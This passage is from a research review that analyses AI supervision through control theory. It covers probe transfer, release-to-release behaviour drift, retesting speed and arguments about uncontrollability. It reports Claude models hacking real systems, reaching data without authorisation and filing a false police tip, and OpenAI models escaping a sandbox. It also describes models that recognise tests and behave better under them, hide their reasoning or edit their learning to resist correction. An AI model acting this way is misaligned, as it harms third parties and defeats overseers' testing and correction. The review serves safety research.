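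*Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with the same perplexity end up with the same capabilities, even when no one could have predicted those capabilities. If this holds generally, perplexity is a good summary of the system's state, but the map from perplexity to each capability is unknown and still has to be measured at each new level of perplexity.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether a curve fitted to older models holds for later ones. For each of six benchmarks, the curve estimates the score that only the top 2 per cent of open-weight models exceed at a given level of pre-training compute. They fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, for three successive pairs of periods up to March 2025. On four benchmarks, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning,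 the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On hard mathematics problems, and to a lesser extent on following instructions, more than the intended 2 per cent of new models scored above the curve, most clearly in the earliest pair of periods.

This is a success, but a limited one. With a target of 2 per cent above the curve, an error of 2 points can mean that twice as many models score above it as expected. Averaged over all the tests, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues also checked each curve only at levels of compute that the earlier models had covered. They therefore tested whether the same compute gives the same score a few months later, but did not test predictions for much larger models.

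They also suggest why mathematics was different. Base models score close to the best fine-tuned models on knowledge-heavy tests, but far below them on mathematics. Mathematics scores thus depend more on post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant), and post-training methods were improving quickly. Compute was the only variable in the curve, so better methods appeared as a shift of the curve itself, much as the brake panel appeared as a change in the aircraft's drag coefficient.

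Predictions get better if the new model contributes a few measurements of its own. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. After a transformation that stretches the ends of the percentage scale, they found that two numbers per model and two per benchmark account for most of the pattern:

transformed score ≈ p₁·q₁ + p₂·q₂

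where the p's belong to the model and the q's to the benchmark. To imitate the arrival of new models, they took 27 of them and predicted each from scores that predated its release plus five scores of its own. The median error was 4.83 points, so half the predictions missed by more than that.

In control terms, the structure and the q's carried over from older models, and five measurements were enough to estimate the two p's. The published scores come from different test setups, which probably accounts for part of the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models, so the method has no q's for an ability that has just appeared and that nobody has tested in older models.

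### Moving probes between versions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for a given input. It takes a weighted sum of one layer's activations to predict, for example, whether a request is harmful. The usual measure of its quality is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

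Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to separate unsafe from safe prompts on four open base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The probes were then applied unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on output from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. On a second set of 2,474 prompts not used for training, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

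A turn of 35 degrees alone would leave a probe with cos 35° = 82 per cent of the separation between the two classes. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88 to 98 per cent, so they lost less than the angle implied. However, they were still mediocre detectors, because they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of prompts that sound harmful but are benign.

Other probes fared worse. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four safety tasks on two open chat models and tested them after 12 kinds of update, at six layers, with five versions of each probe. This gave 2,520 usable combinations. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices did so in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, and in about one case in seven the AUC fell below 0.70,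 which Duan had set in advance as the limit of usefulness. The task mattered as much as the update:

| What the probe detects | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful prompts | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | 4% |
| Requests a model should refuse | 8% | 0% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan trained the most stable probe, shown in the last row, on XSTest, the same prompts Tsatsos used. Tsatsos also picked the best layer for each model, while Duan's results include layers where probes did badly. A broad distinction, such as safe versus unsafe, may survive fine-tuning better than a narrow one, such as whether a text contains a phone number.

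Most of the probe failures Duan found could be repaired. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost accuracy in the cases he checked, so the information was still there but had moved. Another repair needs no labelled examples. The engineer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. In a set of 216 probes, 111 had gone stale, and this method repaired all of them. Duan's standard was lenient, since he counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of what it had lost or reached an AUC of 0.70, but the personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original level.

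He also trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. For kinds of update that were not in its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. For a language model that was not in its training data, it was hardly better than the table.

Probes also carry over between checkpoints during training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses probes on a model's activations to predict whether it will get a task right. Probes trained on early pre-training checkpoints of two open models kept an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoints. The paper attributes this to an invariant property of the architecture, but two model families and a moderately accurate probe are limited evidence for such a strong claim.

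*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming results. The AUC of a toxicity classifier fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, and most of its errors came with high confidence. But the researchers added artificial noise to the activations instead of updating the model, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The noise also seems to have been larger than described. They equate a noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree, but independent noise of that size in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of 0.02·√896 ≈ 0.6. For a signal of length 1, that is a turn of about 31 degrees. Tsatsos's successors turned about as far without harming the probes, presumably because an update moves similar texts in similar ways, while independent noise scatters them.

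Steering vectors are directions that an engineer adds to a model's activations to change what the model does. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained such vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and tested them on other models in the same family. In base models, vectors trained on the instruction-tuned or mathematics-tuned versions gave 28 to 74 per cent of the gain from the base models' own vectors. This suggests that directions fitted to one version may work less well for steering the next version than for reading its activations, although the comparison is loose because the steering and reading results come from different tasks and models.

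### When the answers change and the representation does not

A probe shows what information a model contains, which its answers may not reflect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them in the wrong order. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity by an average of 0.34, where sensitivity is the distance between the average scores of the two kinds of text, in standard deviations.

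On another task, judging whether negated statements are true, post-training had the opposite effect. Probes could recover whether a statement was true almost perfectly from every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect this until post-training corrected them. Laubrock also showed that adding only 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed judgments of chat messages.

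Perrier's toy model assumes a fixed map from state to output, but in Laubrock's experiments, training mainly changed the map from the internal representation to the answer. So even if a supervisor's probe still works after an update, the supervisor cannot assume that the model's answers relate to what the probe measures in the same way as before.

### Behaviour from one release to the next

Researchers can compare the outputs of commercial models even though they cannot see inside them. An influential early comparison, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that they also asked the same version twice, and its answers disagreed in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases. A comparison of releases needs a baseline like this because some apparent drift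 is randomness in the answers.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, followed four lines of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) through three generations each, with 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. From one generation to the next, a score moved by 8.0 points on average, 3.6 times as much as their model of sampling noise predicts. Of these changes, 47.5 per cent were for the worse. On one test of social bias, Qwen's score rose from 40.7 to 65.0 per cent and then fell to 43.0, so a supervisor extrapolating a slow drift would have missed both changes. The models were small, with at most 12 billion weights, and four of the five tests were adapted versions, so the exact sizes of the changes may not carry over to larger models.

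A new version of a model can also score higher on average but get questions wrong that the old version answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for these reversals in open models. In the programming test MBPP, they found 17 to 40 per update among the 121 to 296 problems that the old version had solved. They then tried to predict the reversals from signals such as the new model's confidence and its disagreement with the old one. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, and measures of disagreement helped more often for code and harder mathematics. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

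The most detailed comparison of recent commercial models concerns peer review. Jizhou Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (not the control theorist of the earlier sections), had 20 models released during 2026 review papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. On a common sample of 24 papers, less a few exclusions, the share that Claude Opus rated as acceptable was:

| Opus version | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5 | 5.5 |
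|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated acceptable | 82% | 46% | 54% | 17% | 12% |

On 183 randomly drawn papers, the acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5. On 60 papers, it fell by 53 points between two versions of Google's Gemini. Repeating the reviews with the same version changed the accept-or-reject decision for at most 5 of 24 papers, so randomness explains little of these drops. OpenAI's models were strict in every generation, accepting between 0 and 29 per cent of papers.

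The ranking of papers was much more stable than the verdicts. Guo asked the models to place each paper on a percentile scale. On 57 papers, the rankings from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between repeated runs of one version. A conference could therefore set a new percentile threshold for each version and keep much of the information. The ratings are less useful for this because Opus 5.5 gave 21 of the 24 papers the same rating.

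The two versions also responded differently to instructions. Telling the models that about 30 per cent of submissions are accepted raised the share for Opus 4.6 from 82 to 92 per cent and left the share for Opus 5.5 at 12 per cent. When a single line replaced the long system prompt of the software that ran the models, the share for Opus 4.6 fell to 57 per cent and none of Opus 5.5's ratings changed. In the notation of the earlier sections, both a and b had changed, so an instruction that corrected the old version may have no effect on the new one.

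Opus 5.5 seems to be a stricter reviewer partly because it is more capable. Guo removed the scores from the written reviews and had an OpenAI model rate the papers from the remaining text. It rated 35 to 38 per cent of papers acceptable from the Opus 4.6 reviews, but 1 per cent from the Opus 5.5 reviews. Most of the gap remained after he had the reviews rewritten in neutral language. The Opus 5.5 reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper instead of 12, and the papers' text supported nearly the same share of them, 83 per cent against 87. The newer model found more faults, most of them apparently real, so a threshold fitted to the older model rejected more papers.

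A model's behaviour can change even when its name does not, because some names in a provider's programming interface refer to whatever the provider currently serves. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 under one such name in August and October 2025. In long conversations, the model showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones in August, and about the reverse in October. A different research team produced the August results, so differences in setup could have contributed, but ChatGPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both sets of tests.

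A name that pins the exact weights offers more, but not complete, protection. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured a pinned model in June and again in August. One component of its bias had halved while another was unchanged, and the model had begun to refuse two questions. It used extended reasoning in 59 per cent of the June runs and in all of the August runs, which suggests that the provider had changed how it served the model. The paper concludes that pinning a model's weights does not pin its behavior. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote it and failed one the next day, but ordinary randomness explains a single case just as well.

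### Parameter drift or new structure

By this test, many ordinary updates look like parameter changes. Quantization barely changes the model. Fine-tuning shifts the activations, and a linear map reverses the shift. A new model's benchmark scores fit the old two-number pattern after five measurements, and a new threshold would recover much of Opus's usefulness as a reviewer. These changes mostly arrive all at once with a release rather than building up slowly, so resetting the fit at each release suits them better than a forgetting factor.

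Refitting can require a lot of data or expert labelling. Estimating the two numbers in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's pattern takes only five test scores, but a full linear map between the activations of two models as wide as the smallest in Tsatsos's study (3,584 numbers) has almost 13 million entries. Duan's repair is practical only because it uses unlabelled prompts, which cost almost nothing, whereas verdicts on research papers or dangerous abilities require labels from experts.

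Some cases remain unclear. Zhang and colleagues' mathematics curve may be drifting, or it may lack a variable for post-training methods. In Guo's study, two successive versions of OpenAI's small Luna model produced rankings of the papers with a correlation of only 0.10, and changing the threshold would not fix that disagreement. But the study had only about 24 papers, so the true correlation could plausibly be 0.4.

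The evidence that models are easy to refit also comes from updates that could hardly have changed the structure. Tsatsos and Duan could move a probe from an old model to a new one only if both had the same architecture and split text into tokens the same way. Sheng and Lu could compare internal activations for only three of their updates, because the other models differed in width. The comparisons between releases used the same questions and recorded the same kinds of answer for every version, so they could not detect a new kind of action.

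The structure of a fitted model is most likely to need changing when the AI system gains new tools, new kinds of memory or access to restricted data. Records made before Big Sleep's developers connected a debugger to the bare model contained no debugger use, so refitting to those records could not have supplied the missing term. The extra budget in *CyberGym-E2E* is a milder case. Evaluators can vary the budget in advance and measure its effect before anyone deploys the system, provided they test budgets as high as later users will set.

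## Whether AI systems can be retested fast enough, safely and reliably

Supervisors who refit their models of an AI system at each release need new test results. In control terms, they are repeating system identification on a plant that keeps changing. This works only if the results arrive while they still apply to the system in use, the tests do little damage, and the system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

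### The pace of change

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that lead equals about four months of progress. Six days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

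Anthropic seems to be moving faster than this trend. The main evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluation group that worked at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the factor to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

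METR's staff tentatively attribute about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI doing part of the research, and they are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the factor of two may not hold for messier work. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

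The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Only the scores of unreleased models rule this out, and most outside testers have no access to those models.

### How long an assessment takes

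METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety reports show how long careful outside assessment takes. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that a staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the same section of the August report. The table compares these delays with the progress the best models would make in the meantime, at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year and at 1.9 times that rate, or about 27 points a year.

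| METR's assessment | Period counted | Days | Points gained at 14 a year | Points gained at 27 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Version of 11 February to review of 12 March | 29 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| February risk report | End of February to review of 8 May | 69 or more | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Pace of research at Anthropic | Start of work on 12 August to publication on 5 November | 85 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
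| August risk report | Models as of 15 July to review of 5 November | 113 | 4.3 | 8.4 |

The last column is rough because it multiplies an industry-wide slope by a factor measured at one company on a slightly different scale. It still shows that the best models can gain several points in the time a review takes. In the August case, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. By the time METR published these findings, Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

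Academic evidence lags further behind the newest systems. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, which the reviewers describe as one generation behind the frontier.

Running a benchmark takes far less time than any of these assessments. The slow parts are interviewing staff, interpreting ambiguous results and agreeing on what to publish, and faster computers will not speed those up much. The tests may also become harder to run. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

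### Rules for when to retest

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and behaviour, with each release. Under its safety policy, it also publishes a risk report every three to six months. In six months, the best score would rise by 7 points at Epoch's rate and by 13 or 14 at the faster one.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, which the code says can happen through new tools or more inference compute. They also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Updating after a material change suits systems that improve without a new base model, but someone has to notice the change first, and that usually requires a test.

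Guo's limit on how slowly a controller may sample an unknown plant is only an analogy for these intervals. The growth rate in his theorem bounds how fast an uncontrolled plant moves away from its target, whereas a benchmark index measures what a model can do. A model could gain 14 points on the index and be no harder to supervise. His controller also gets an exact measurement of the whole state, which no set of tests provides. Finally, a frozen model keeps the same weights until its developer replaces it, so one good test before each release could be enough for the weights, even if the next release were years away.

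Unlike Guo's controller, a developer can also hold the plant still. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from training. Much of a model's later training consists of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, that score the model on success. A badly built task can reward cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing these tasks faster than its reviewers could vet them, so in April it stopped all changes to them for about a month. Its staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks then in use and returned them to use only after repairs.

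The freeze lengthened the dwell time until the checks could catch up. Developers can therefore partly control how fast their systems change relative to testing. But a developer that slows down loses time against competitors, and Anthropic argues that slowing the whole industry would take coordination between companies and governments.

### When a test does harm

Probing a plant means pushing it, and a push can do damage. During 2026 tests of AI models repeatedly affected real computer systems.

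Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups unintended actions by Claude into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and briefed the White House.

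Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police tip form about a homicide and claimed to have seen someone matching the description nearby. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026 that the tip went to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam, and that the police said it was unacceptable that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

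Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than those it reported over the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of the summer cases, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The partner's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models were also running without the safeguards that block hacking in released versions, as is usual when testers want to measure a model's full ability.

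Finding the incidents was itself a form of system identification, and it was slow. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. That search missed a batch of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident there, dating from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected the 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Because the models under review were also Claude models, the reviewer might share some of their blind spots.

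Better configuration would have prevented these four incidents, but not every such incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, through a previously unknown flaw.

Anthropic responded by pausing some of its tests and adding more protections. A classifier now detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. After the October findings, the company also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Outside partners should keep the sandbox offline by default. Before the real tests begin, they should have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.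 They should also check that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.

The suspension makes testing safer but may make it less informative. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that some evaluations may need internet access. Engineers can build copies of websites inside a sandbox, but a copy contains only what they thought to include. The October cases involved odd details of real sites, such as a gap in an access check or a form that should have been left alone. If the copies lack such details, testers cannot tell whether the next version has stopped exploiting them until it is in ordinary use on the live internet, where users and third parties bear the risk. A cautious controller in dual control theory faces the same dilemma, because weak inputs do little harm but also yield little information about the system.

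### When the system recognizes the test

All the identification methods in the earlier sections assume that the plant responds to a test input as it would to the same input at any other time. This assumption may fail for a language model, which, unlike an aircraft, can sometimes distinguish a test from real use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, against a human baseline of 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary conversations, which is a problem because mistakes by agents also do the most damage.

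There is evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognizing the tests.

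Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 when it takes the task to be real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes no tests, 3,000 trials give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it recognizes 90 per cent of them, reaching the same chance takes 30,000 trials. If it recognizes every test of that kind, no number of trials is enough. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials would normally infer a rate below 1 in 1,000, but with 90 per cent recognition the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Testers seldom know the recognition rate, so they can't be sure how much to correct for it.

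Uuk and colleagues are more sceptical about these abilities. They rate the evidence for situational awareness, a broader property that includes a model's knowledge of itself, as "weakly implausible". The strongest study they reviewed found evidence against it, and two positive studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorized text. A stricter scoring standard would make the rating "highly implausible", and a more generous one could make it "weakly plausible". The distinction between awareness and memory matters less for testing than for theory, because a model that behaves well only because a prompt resembles tests in its training data gives just as misleading a result as one that understands its situation. The studies also predate the current models, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company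 believes.

The opposite mistake, taking reality for a test, can also be dangerous because a system may then do things it would otherwise avoid. In the summer's incidents, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic suspects that the models interpreted later signs of a real internet connection to fit that belief. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access, because the instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong.

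### Abilities that the test does not bring out

A test can also underestimate a model that isn't deliberately underperforming. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and when it is done poorly, they can mistake a weak test for a weak model. For example, a larger budget alone raised the success rate on the cybersecurity tasks in the previous section.

Goemans and colleagues give examples of improvements large enough to change how models rank. A method that has a model combine and refine several of its own attempts raised Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to about the level of OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. People outside the developer also find such improvements. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system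 around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to use in its attacks.

The highest score that anyone could ever get from a model is a poor target for testing, because it depends on methods that nobody has invented yet. Goemans and colleagues describe a more practical standard that developers increasingly use: what someone with given resources could get from the model within a given time. This makes results easier to interpret, but they go out of date. A score measured in January may be too low by June, even if the model's weights have not changed, because scaffolds improve and computing gets cheaper.

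A model might also hold back on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how the group checked for this in GPT-5. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely and revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. The review depends on the reasoning being a fair record of how the model reached its answers, and the checklist depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge, neither of which testers can fully verify. Training on a model's reasoning can make it a less reliable record, because the model may learn to hide what it is really doing. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but found that it had happened accidentally in a fraction of its runs.

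### More realistic tests and monitoring in use

One way to judge a test is to try it on a system with a known fault. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own practice tasks that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. A second language model simulated the computer systems, so nothing real was at risk. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. The same model before this training, and several released models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

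The experiment shows that the simulations can expose at least one kind of bad model, which a clean record alone cannot show. It is weaker evidence about a model that recognizes simulations, because the cheating model was not trained to hide its behaviour. Anthropic also reruns the test with small changes to the environment and examines the model's internal activity to find out what the model believed during the test.

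Monitoring a system in use avoids the problem of realism because the inputs are real. It also covers the tools, budgets and stored skills that users add after release, which is why Goemans and colleagues recommend it as a complement to testing before release. Anthropic used to review only a sample of transcripts from most of its evaluations, and only afterwards. It has since extended monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. However, like ordinary operating data from a feedback loop, these records cover only situations that have arisen, so they may contain nothing about a rare emergency until it occurs.

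Uuk and colleagues expect both approaches to be weakest where failure would do the most harm. None of the 19 studies they reviewed was highly informative about behaviour outside the laboratory, and they doubt that a study of the most dangerous abilities could be both highly informative and responsible. For example, a fully realistic test of whether a model can copy itself to outside computers would have to give it the chance to do so. Evidence from real use can't replace such tests, because the worst incidents might go undetected or be impossible to reverse.

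## The argument that a system gaining capabilities cannot be controlled

Slow reviews and unreliable tests make an AI system hard to supervise. Some writers go further and argue that nobody can stay in control of a system that keeps gaining capabilities, however good the tests become. They differ widely in how much they use control theory, and they mostly use its oldest and most general results.

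### Yampolskiy on uncontrollability

The best-known version is by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who concludes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that humanity could not remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He analyses only the case he considers worst, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases to future work. He accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. Where human extinction is at stake, he counts anything short of complete safety as failure.

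In his main argument, Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car. Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, a car told to stop does so at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses from the order that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them. Yampolskiy argues that explicit control fails because a machine given the order "Disobey!" disobeys whether it follows the order or refuses it, and that delegated control fails because the machine is in charge. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

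The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every order a person can put into words. No human assistant can either, and this limit has little to do with superintelligence or gaining capabilities. A controller has to keep the plant within acceptable limits, which doesn't require the plant to obey contradictory orders. The point about delegation is stronger, since a machine that decides everything for people's own good is not under their control in any ordinary sense. But it leaves open whether one of the compromises could work well enough.

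Yampolskiy uses control theory only briefly, as supporting evidence. He cites controllability (some input can bring the plant to any given state) and observability (the outputs reveal the state), and notes that some plants lack them. But engineers check these properties for each plant, and a linear plant with randomly chosen matrices almost always has both. He also cites Touchette and Lloyd's result that each bit of information a controller gathers can reduce the plant's disorder by at most one bit more than is possible without feedback. This limits how much a controller can do with its information, but does not make control impossible.

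Yampolskiy puts more weight on two results from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of self-regulating systems. Ashby's law of requisite variety requires a controller to have enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem holds that the best regulator of a system must be a model of it. He concludes that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. He does not discuss adaptive control or plants that change with time in this passage.

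Yampolskiy puts more weight on changes in the system in his later statements. In a 2024 remark quoted in *Designing for perpetual control*, he compares permanent AI safety to perpetual motion, because the system keeps learning and rewriting its code and every new version has to be as safe as the last. The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* reports his view that controlling a general AI would require people to explain its decisions, predict its reactions and verify its accuracy. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down arguments from podcast interviews into premises. Yampolskiy's premises include the claims that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, that such a system can store parts of its code outside itself, and that existential risks allow no second attempt.

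### Machines that keep learning

A small group of researchers studies what it calls limits to control. Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop*, the programme for a June 2025 meeting, describes continued control over AI as a hypothesis that needs serious investigation. Some of the group are sceptical of its own tools. Anders Sandberg, for example, subtitled his talk on theoretical limits "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

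Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, describes control as a loop of five steps. The controller detects what is happening, models it, simulates what will follow, compares the result with its goal, and corrects the difference. Each step has limits. Sensors miss some effects, models leave out variables, small errors grow in chaotic systems, and corrections arrive late. Ellen grants that every method of control is incomplete, so he asks whether more control is possible than is necessary.

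He also argues that the losses multiply from step to step. If each step handled 95 per cent of the relevant effects, for example, the whole loop would handle 77 per cent. But a feedback loop runs repeatedly, so the losses build up only if it keeps missing the same effects. If it missed a random 23 per cent each time, it would miss only about 1 per cent of the effects on all of its first three passes.

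Ellen argues that machinery that maintained and reproduced itself would be subject to natural selection. Error correction would remove only the harmful variants it could detect, and the rest would spread, much as pesticides leave resistant insects behind. He concludes that the machinery would eventually change conditions on Earth in ways that favored its own survival, and that humans would die out. Such selection is plausible, but its strength depends on how many variants arise and how faithfully they copy themselves, and Ellen estimates neither. He says that his post contains no formal reasoning. One reader replied that he had described a plausible scenario rather than a logical necessity, which seems right.

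### Control as a snapshot

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) makes a narrower claim about agents that can edit how they learn. Wang and colleagues write that control of such an agent "becomes a snapshot property", because tests and restrictions establish how it behaves now, but it may later change how it responds to correction.

Wang and colleagues' theory comes from machine learning, with cybernetics only as historical background. They define controllability as the degree to which tests and rules can constrain an agent's current behaviour. Engineers use the word to mean the ability to steer the plant from now on. That is closer to what Wang and colleagues call teachability, the agent's ability to still learn from human correction after any self-edits its safeguards permit.

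An agent could stop being teachable without any hostility. If it learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and corrections tend to lower its reward, it may edit its own learning rule to give corrections less weight. In the notation of the earlier sections, this shrinks b, the plant's response to the controller's input, towards zero.

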